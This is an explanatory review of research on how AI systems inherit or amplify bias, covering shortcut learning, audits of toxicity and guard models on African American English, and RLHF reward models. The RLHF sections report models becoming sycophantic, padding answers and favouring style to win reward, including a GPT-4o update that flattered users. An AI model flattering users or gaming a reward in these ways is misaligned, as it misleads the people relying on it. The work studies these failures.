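A larger model can sometimes overcome a misleading cue because the cue is very reliable. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. As a shortcut, a model could check only whether the largest number was odd or even. The researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the models on examples where it was always wrong. The table shows the share of 30 training runs in which a model got every test example right at some point.

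| How often the shortcut worked in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang explain the result by "shortcut saturation". Suppose a model relies on the shortcut and gives the shortcut's answer a 90% probability. Each example that fits the shortcut pulls the prediction up with a strength of 0.1, the distance from 90% to certainty, and each exception pulls it down with a strength of 0.9. If 900 of 1,000 examples fit the shortcut, their weak pulls balance the strong pulls of the 100 exceptions, so a model that can learn nothing else stays at 90%. A model with a second layer may be able to use the exceptions' strong pulls to learn the true rule. In the two-layer models in the table's last row, exceptions exerted about 17 times as much pull as ordinary examples by the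 end of training, compared with 9 times in the one-layer models. These measurements fit the explanation but do not prove it.

Depth did not help on every task. It helped again when the shortcut was the first number instead of the largest, and when the models had to find the remainder after dividing the sum by three and the shortcut was the first number. But when the shortcut in the remainder task was the largest number, a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs, more than any two-layer model. With a smaller range of numbers, two-layer models with two heads learned the odd-or-even task in every run even when the shortcut was uninformative, so the 0% in the table reflects models failing to learn a hard task, not a bias. With a stronger weight penalty, 21 of 30 two-layer models reached a perfect score at the highest imbalance, but 15 of them later returned to using the shortcut.

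These results are compatible with the V-shape. In both studies, models that were too small to learn the real task usually fell back on the easy cue, and some extra capacity helped. Chou and Hoang's largest model had only two layers, so it may have been too small to show amplification rising on the other side of the V. They also counted perfect scores, which would not reveal a large model's slight reliance on a cue. The turning point seems to depend on how hard the real task is compared with the cue, so it does not occur at a fixed number of parameters.

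### Pretrained students and wrong labels

Nearly all of these models were small and trained from scratch. A pretrained student already recognises much of what makes a post hostile, so it should rely less on dialect than a small network without pretraining. But it also recognises dialect better, and Hall and colleagues' results suggest that the difference between these two abilities matters more than either ability alone.

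Size alone does little to protect pretrained image models from misleading cues. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match pictures with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It compared each model's size with its overall accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, and with its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately in two bias tests. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means larger models always did better.

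| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Hair colour, with gender as a misleading cue | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Type of car, with two misleading cues | 0.05 | 0.41 |

In 26 comparisons that changed only model size, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet. On the worst group, it lost an average of 0.6 points in the hair test and 4.2 in the car test, although the car results were split almost evenly between gains and losses. Carefully filtered training data seemed to help more. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group in the car test, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size, though the two sets of models also differed in design. None of the models received labels for these tasks, so the study shows which associations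 a student may have from pretraining, before it learns from a biased supervisor's labels.

Experiments with wrong labels are rarer. Liu and colleagues trained both supervisor and student on the usual skewed mix of pictures. In the supervisors' training data, a misleading cue, such as the background or a person's gender, usually matched the label. The pretrained students were still more accurate on average than their supervisors on all four datasets. So a pretrained student does not necessarily worsen the errors from such a cue, at least when its supervisor's labels are mostly right.

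When labels are wrong, a BiasAmp of zero is no longer a good target. Wang and Russakovsky warn that the measure treats the labels as correct. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its BiasAmp was close to zero at almost every cut-off, yet its false positive rates differed widely between two racial groups. In the example with toxic rates of 60% and 20%, suppose that only 20% of the posts in each group are really toxic and that all the annotators' errors are on harmless AAE posts. The annotators have then mislabelled half of those harmless posts. A student with a BiasAmp of zero could repeat every one of their errors, while a perfect student would score −0.2. Hall and colleagues recommend choosing a model's size and training time to minimise amplification, but with biased labels, a trainer who aimed for zero would reject the better student.

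Shortcut saturation also depends on correct labels, because the student has to learn something true from the exceptions. A trainer can lose this benefit by using a loss that gives less weight to surprising labels, such as the one Liu and colleagues used to retrain on confident examples. They cite a 2020 study by Nam and colleagues in which this loss amplified bias when the labels were correct but the sample was skewed.

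In the earlier example with a reclaimed word, annotators marked 225 of 250 harmless posts as toxic, so the 25 correct labels are the exceptions. Like the exceptions in the number task, they would strongly influence the student's training. But those 25 posts may differ from the other 225 only in who labelled them. If so, their wording doesn't explain why their labels differ, and the student can only memorise those labels unless its pretraining already favours the right answer.

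## Are more capable toxicity classifiers less biased?

Most of the experiments on amplification used small networks and artificial cues. Audits test finished systems by giving them posts from different groups, or harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, and comparing the errors. Researchers have audited word-counting classifiers, pretrained classifiers such as BERT, and language models that moderate by following written instructions. The newer systems detect hate much better, but they have improved less evenly at handling harmless posts.

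### One simple classifier, five sets of labels

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a logistic regression classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, using words and short phrases as features and no pretraining. Two of the sets were the Davidson and Founta datasets. Waseem and Hovy had labelled the third themselves, feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled the fourth at Waseem's request, and the fifth was a harassment dataset from a team led by Golbeck. They ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language was strongly Black-aligned or white-aligned, according to the dialect software of Blodgett and colleagues.

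| Training labels | Class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (activists) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

Labels from activists did not prevent the disparity. The spam results suggest that perceived hostility is not the only cause, since the classifier also labelled Black-aligned tweets as spam more often, and spam has nothing to do with offence. Nobody had labelled the test tweets, so some of the disparity could reflect real differences between the tweets. The researchers therefore compared only tweets that contained the same word, either a form of the n-word or a sexist slur. In most cases the disparity shrank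 but did not disappear.

Davidson and colleagues chose a simple classifier because they expected any bias to come from the training data rather than the classifier. They also avoided pretrained features, which might have added a bias of their own. Their study shows that many label sets produce biased students, but it does not test whether a stronger student would do better.

### HateCheck and the first pretrained classifiers

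*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases covering 29 abilities that a hate speech classifier needs. The researchers chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Each harmless case, such as "I love immigrants", is a small variation on a hateful one, such as "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers removed any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

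They tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial systems, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of cases each system got right.

| Test cases | BERT classifiers | Perspective | SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful: open dislike of a group | 88.6% and 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hateful: slur used as an insult | 60.4% and 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmless: neutral mention of a group | 20.6% and 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
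| Harmless: swearing | 99.0% and 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% and 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Harmless: reclaimed slur | 39.5% and 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

Perspective was the best at detecting hate and handled neutral mentions of groups much better than the BERT classifiers, perhaps because Jigsaw had worked on identity terms for years by then. But it wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and condemnations of hate more often than the BERT classifiers did, so one kind of false positive can evidently fall while another stays common.

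SiftNinja scored perfectly on neutral mentions because it rarely flagged anything that lacked a slur, and it missed 92% of openly hateful statements. An audit that counted only false positives on identity terms would have ranked it the fairest of the four.

### Perspective and African American English

*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective and five other ready-made tools on African American English (AAE). Two of the five were versions of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, one of them called "Unbiased". The other three measured sentiment. The researchers counted how often expressions from an AAE dictionary appeared in tweets, subtitles of film reviews and interview transcripts. They then tested whether these expressions raised a tool's score after controlling for swear words, parts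 of speech and other features of the text.

The expressions raised Perspective's toxicity score in all three kinds of text. They raised Detoxify Unbiased's score in the reviews and interviews but not in the tweets. Spelling alone could have a large effect. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, while Detoxify Unbiased scored them at 0.02 and 0.53, respectively.

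However, the number of expressions is a doubtful measure of dialect. The white interviewees used more of them per interview (480) than the African American interviewees did (434), so the dictionary must contain many phrases that are common in other varieties of English. The researchers also compared pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 187 pairs and fewer in 30. Sentence length may account for part of this, since longer sentences tend to contain more expressions of any kind.

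Two sentiment tools based on word lists showed less bias than the tools trained on data. This is only weak evidence that simpler tools are fairer, because a tool that rarely detects negativity can't score groups very differently. One of the two, Vader, gave a negativity score of zero to all six of the researchers' example sentences, including one with a form of the n-word.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain in service until December 31, 2026. Its history will be hard to reconstruct after that. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. It cites a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues that rescored a well-known set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic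 to harmless and 232 the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic.

A change of that size can make a system look fairer even if it handles dialect no better. If a later version flags half as many harmless posts in each group, the gap between the groups' false positive rates halves, but the ratio stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These scores give later researchers a fixed baseline, but nobody will be able to run new sentences through the old model.

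### Guard models in eleven languages

Platforms are replacing classifiers like Perspective with guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is harmful. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models alongside two older kinds of system, a list of offensive words and a pretrained toxicity classifier. The guard models were PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, but they didn't test its products.

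The test used HateCheck and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten other languages without using translation. Each system had to rank hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing above harmless statements that look hateful, such as quotations that condemn hate. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The word list and the annotators give only yes-or-no answers, so their score is the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and their accuracy on harmless ones.

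| | English | Average of nine languages, including English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaking annotators | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

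The larger guard models did much better than the smaller one in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and Hindi. The gap between the best and worst language therefore grew with capability, from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. Native speakers did well on the Arabic and Hindi cases, so those cases can be judged. PolyGuard's training data included both languages, so missing languages don't fully explain the problem.

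The two Qwen3Guard models give the cleanest comparison of model size because they come from the same family. The larger one wrongly flagged fewer harmless cases in every language, but the difference in how many harmful cases the two models missed varied widely by language.

| | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless cases flagged, English | 41.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmless cases flagged, Arabic | 43.4% | 28.7% |
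| Harmless cases flagged, Hindi | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Hateful cases missed, English | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Hateful cases missed, Arabic | 49.7% | 63.4% |
| Hateful cases missed, Hindi | 72.1% | 77.1% |

The gap in false positive rates between English and Arabic hardly changed, going from 2.1 points to 2.5, while the gap in missed hate grew from about 35 points to 55. An audit of false positives alone would show an improvement for everyone and rank Hindi as the best-treated language, even though the models missed about three quarters of the hate in Hindi.

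Better ranking doesn't guarantee fewer false positives either. PolyGuard ranked English cases slightly better than the large Qwen3Guard but wrongly flagged 61% of the harmless ones, compared with 26%, because the two models have different thresholds for what counts as harmful. Both are designed to judge requests to chatbots, so this test was outside their intended use.

Comparisons across many languages also exaggerate differences when the samples are small. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. To account for this, they shuffled results between languages to estimate the gap that chance would produce. The gaps in missed hate were clearly larger than that, but the larger guard models' gaps in false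 positives were not.

These results are about languages and may not carry over to dialects. Only the English harmless cases include reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages in *Multilingual HateCheck* have no direct equivalent. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the cases with reclaimed slurs.

### Language models and reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined reclaimed slurs more closely. It used the 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and Chance and Chang treated the majority answer as the correct label. They compared four guard models with four general-purpose language models, using Perspective as a baseline.

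The systems' agreement with the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat this, and only after the researchers added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Systems built for moderation did not consistently do better or worse than the others.

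All the general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit does not show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

The systems did best on the sexist slur and worst on the n-word, where the highest agreement was 0.04. Chance and Chang suggest that moderation systems are least able to interpret the language of Black communities, but the ranking may also reflect disagreement among the community members who labeled the data. Their agreement with one another followed the same order and was barely above chance for the n-word. With so little agreement, another panel might have produced a different majority, and even an excellent model could score close to zero. WildGuard's result does not depend on these labels, since a system that flags everything makes no distinctions.

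Better instructions helped some systems, though not always by making them better at telling reclaimed language from derogatory language. The guard model ShieldGemma takes a written policy as part of its input. Adding a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules raised its score for identifying reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1. For posts with the n-word, however, the statement mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient towards the word, lowering the estimated probability of a violation by 15 points for reclaimed uses and 13 points for derogatory ones.

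### Stability in Bangla annotation

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) compared 17 language models with 3 billion to roughly 200 billion parameters. The models labeled 5,000 Bangla comments as one of five kinds of harmful content or as "not hateful". The prompt told each model to act as an annotator with a particular identity, such as "female" or "journalist", and the researchers counted how often its label changed when they changed the identity.

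Model size did not reliably predict stability. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, changed only 0.86% of its labels between "female" and "not female". GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers estimate at 20 billion, changed 31.45% between "journalist" and "not journalist". Some large models were also very stable, including OpenAI's o1 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The researchers classed seven of the 17 models as more reliable, including three of the seven below 15 billion parameters and three of the six above 50 billion. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, and the models also differ in age and training.

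A model can give stable labels and still be biased. One that marked every AAE post as toxic, whatever identity the prompt gave it, would get a perfect stability score. And a model that changes its label when the identity changes may be following the prompt correctly, since real annotators with different identities judge some posts differently. The study is a reason not to assume that larger models make better annotators, but it provides little evidence about whether they mislabel posts by some groups of writers more often than others.

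### Do larger models have fairer judgement to fall back on?

A pretrained student can correct a biased label only if its pretraining favours a better answer. Larger models understand African American English (AAE) better, which should help them tell a joke from an insult. But they have also had more opportunity to learn people's prejudices against AAE speakers.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues separated these two effects in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), later published in *Nature*. They gave language models AAE tweets and versions of the same tweets in standard English, and asked what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race. The models associated AAE with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict a hypothetical defendant who used it. The same models were comparatively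 positive when asked directly about African Americans.

Larger models processed African American English better and showed less open prejudice, but their covert prejudice against its speakers was stronger. Training models on human feedback about their replies made their open stereotypes more positive but left the covert ones in place. A developer who checked only a model's statements about Black people would therefore have missed the covert prejudice.

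These were judgements about character and employment, which may not predict toxicity ratings. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, models penalised AAE much more when rating professional tone than when rating toxicity. A larger model could therefore predict worse job prospects for an AAE writer and still rate that writer's friendly post as harmless.

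Later work also finds that models respond differently to a stated identity than to a dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave 2,219 writing prompts on subjects such as race and religion to two open models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. In some versions the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and in others the user wrote the instruction in AAE. Stating a Black identity made the models refuse more often, while using AAE reduced refusals almost to zero. The answers to AAE users were also more negative on sensitive subjects, particularly politics and religion.

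The AAE condition used one instruction, which the researchers drafted with a language model's help and checked against descriptions of the dialect. Its casual tone ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") may account for some of the effect. Still, the study shows that a dialect can make a model less cautious as well as more critical. Haq and Saldías also cite tests by Bai and colleagues in which larger models, including GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, tended to show more implicit bias than 7-billion-parameter models.

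*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 real AAE tweets and standard English versions of them. When given the start of an AAE tweet, all six generally favored a standard English continuation. For example, five of them favored continuing "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". Grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" was the strongest trigger, whereas vocabulary mattered much more than grammar in the BERT toxicity classifiers that Harris and colleagues tested.

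A preference for standard English doesn't mean that a model would classify AAE as toxic. The comparison may also favour standard English because a language model wrote the standard versions, and such text may be more predictable to other language models. The models' sentiment labels are more relevant to moderation. These labels differed between the AAE and standard versions of a tweet in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the measure.

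Earlier classifiers may have contributed to these weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Google and other developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from pretraining data. Since Perspective flags AAE and reclaimed slurs too often, this filtering removed more of the harmless text that would have shown a model how people use them. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets. Through data filtering, a weak classifier's bias can reach a much stronger model that never trains on the classifier's labels.

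### Why audits cannot settle the question

To tell whether a student inherited, amplified or corrected a bias, a researcher has to know the bias in its training labels. Audits measure only the finished system. Suppose an audit of two toxicity classifiers finds these false positive rate gaps between AAE and other posts:

| | Gap in training labels (unknown to the auditor) | Gap found by the audit |
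| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller system | 30 points | 20 points |
| Larger system | 5 points | 10 points |

The audit correctly finds that the larger system is fairer to use. But the smaller system corrected a third of the bias in its training labels, while the larger one doubled the bias in its own. If both had trained on the smaller system's training labels, the larger one might have been the more biased of the two.

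Most of the systems in these audits differ in several ways at once. PolyGuard and the toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested, for example, differ in size, pretraining data, labels and task. Instructions matter too, as ShieldGemma's response to one added statement shows. Outsiders often can't find out what labels a commercial system was trained on. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who annotated Perspective's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it over-flags AAE because of the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text.

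Two of the audits hold more of these factors constant. Davidson and colleagues kept the type of classifier fixed and varied the labels, but this question requires varying the classifier and keeping the labels fixed. The Qwen3Guard audit comes closer because it compared two sizes of model from one family, but it did not examine whether they had the same training labels or how biased those labels were. It also compared languages, and a larger model may simply have learned more of one language than another.

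### The experiment that would answer it

A direct test would train students of many sizes on one set of biased toxicity labels. The students should all come from one model family, with the same pretraining data and training instructions. The posts should include thousands of harmless ones in AAE, with trusted labels from people who know the dialect. The biased labels should come from annotators who saw the same posts without any information about the writer, so that their errors resemble those in real datasets. Comparing each student's false positive rate gap with the gap in the biased labels would show whether the student inherited, amplified or corrected the bias, and whether this changed with size.

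Some additional runs would help explain the result:

- Asking each model to label the posts before it trains on them would show what judgement it already has to fall back on.
- Training each size on the trusted labels would show whether small students have a gap simply because they can't read AAE.
- Training on labels with the same number of errors placed at random would separate the effect of the pattern from that of the error rate.
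- Testing copies saved at different points in pretraining would separate a model's size from how much it has learned.

The test set has to be large. With 1,000 harmless posts in each group, the difference between two students' gaps would have a standard error of about 2.4 points if their errors were unrelated, so a drop in the gap from 20 points to 15 would be barely detectable. Testing both students on the same posts makes the comparison more precise when they tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers would also have to train each size several times, because fairness measures vary a lot between runs.

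Suitable labels are harder to find than suitable models. The annotation experiment by Sap and colleagues produced roughly the right kind of labels, but its 1,351 tweets are too few to both train a range of students and measure their gaps.

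## What happens when biased judgements are used as a reward?

Training a classifier on biased labels pushes it to reproduce them. Chatbot developers often use people's judgements less directly, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model is trained on these choices to score answers, and a second model is then trained to write answers that score highly. Labels give a classifier a fixed target, but the second model can keep raising its score by doing more of whatever the reward model rewards.

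### From a small preference to a large change

Reward models usually treat the difference between two answers' scores as log-odds. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, annotators should choose the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good replies, one in standard English and one in African American English, and choose the standard one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives standard English a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Random errors would average out and produce no bonus.

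The second model's training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the ideal result. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. A bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a standard English reply by 1.2 if β is 1, and by 7.4 if β is 0.1.

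| Replies in AAE before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45% | 12% |
| 10% | 8% | 1.5% |

In the first row, the model with β at 1 chooses AAE 45% of the time, as the annotators did. With β at 0.1, it amplifies the gap between the two options from 10 percentage points to 76. Real training only approximates the formula. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

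The result also depends on the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that when β is 1, training multiplies the starting model's preference by the annotators' preference. If the starting model uses standard English 80% of the time and annotators choose it 60% of the time, the trained model will use it 86% of the time. The trained model will never give an answer that the starting model never gives, however much annotators like it.

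### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false, is the best-studied case of this amplification. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. It also cites Perez and colleagues, who observed that sycophancy tends to increase with model size.

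*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training increases sycophancy on a given prompt if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for answers that agree with the false belief than for answers that correct it. When β is large, this is roughly a comparison of average rewards. When β is small, a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.1, while 10% of agreeing answers score 0.5 and the rest score 0, for a lower average of 0.05. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with β at 1 lowers this to 49%, but training with β at 0.1 raises it to 85%.

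The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model agrees, so training does little to amplify the bias if the model almost never endorses a false claim. This could protect stronger models on questions they can answer confidently, although Perez and colleagues' observation suggests that it does not protect them in general.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing answers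 had the higher average score and fell on the others. Selecting the highest-scoring answer can therefore amplify an error or correct it, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

These experiments connect the reward to behaviour, but they do not trace the reward back to particular annotators. In theory, the answer the reward favours depends on the annotators' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, which can favour a different answer from the majority's choice. If annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction.

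User feedback can contribute to sycophancy, as a failed update to ChatGPT shows. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Their approval could not reveal the problem because the model had learned to give answers that users like. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

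### Length and style

Annotators' liking for long answers can have a similar effect. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, in which rewarding a chatbot only for length reproduced most of the apparent improvement from RLHF. The effect persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training against a reward model doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the extra length was unnecessary, since a method that rescales the reward to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

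Reward models do not always favour length, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was long and 50% when it was short. The four newer models were 8 to 25 percentage points more accurate when the correct solution was short.

Some of the exaggeration happens before the second model's training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add structure while keeping the content similar, and the models they tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. This resembles the threshold effect in classifiers, because a reward model that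 gives lists even a small bonus will rank the list first whenever the answers are otherwise equal.

But the two percentages come from different pairs of answers, and people also tended to like the rewritten lists. The evidence is stronger for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models chose differently from the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. Across the five features in the study, which also included length and sycophancy, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had therefore learned some preferences that people did not share when they compared answers that differed mainly in one feature.

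Penalising one bias can push the second model towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for length. Its average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty. A likely reason is that shortening answers also removes expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to favour confident answers.

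### Reward models and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English (AAE). The researchers started with RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions. This left 1,843 examples, almost all in what they call White Mainstream English. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. They also used 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, each paired with a mainstream version written by a person.

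All 17 reward models were worse at picking the better answer in African American English (AAE) than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in AAE it scored the reply that gave out the PIN higher.

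The researchers next compared the scores that the same text received in each dialect. The table gives the average difference, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the mainstream English version scored higher.

| Comparison | Range across the 17 models | Models favouring mainstream English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translated RewardBench answers | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 |
| Pairs written by people | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 |
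| Replies to AAE prompts | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 |
| Replies to mainstream prompts | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 |

On the pairs written by people, nine models significantly favoured AAE and two had no clear preference. The translations may explain part of this contrast. AAE speakers judged that the spelling rules preserved meaning well but rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised awkward text as well as dialect. The human-written pairs have a different weakness, because they are mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

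The last two rows show that the reward models favoured mainstream replies whichever dialect the user wrote in. Mire and colleagues did not train a second model on these scores, but the exponential formula implies that doing so would steer conversations with AAE speakers towards mainstream English, unless something else in the reward offset the preference. This may not always be a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is more clearly an error, since nobody benefits when a reward model misjudges which AAE answer is better.

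*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a newer study, found no uniform penalty for AAE. It gave ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, reasoning problems written in both AAE and standard English, with the same correct answer in each. Eight models significantly preferred one dialect on average, but which one depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in AAE. All the effects were small.

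Elle varied the dialect of the question, but the second model chooses between answers to one question. If every answer to an AAE question scores 0.4 lower, the difference cancels out of the formula and training is unaffected. Mire and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt, so their results are better evidence of what training would do, despite the artificial translations.

### Does the bias come from annotators or pretraining?

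Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it can have preferences that no annotator expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, with the same preference data and training settings. They used each reward model to score every one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models already differed in the same way, and the difference tended to be wider between larger models.

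More preference data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training but did not disappear, and the two versions roughly agreed only after about 100,000. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another pair of Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve abilities from pretraining.

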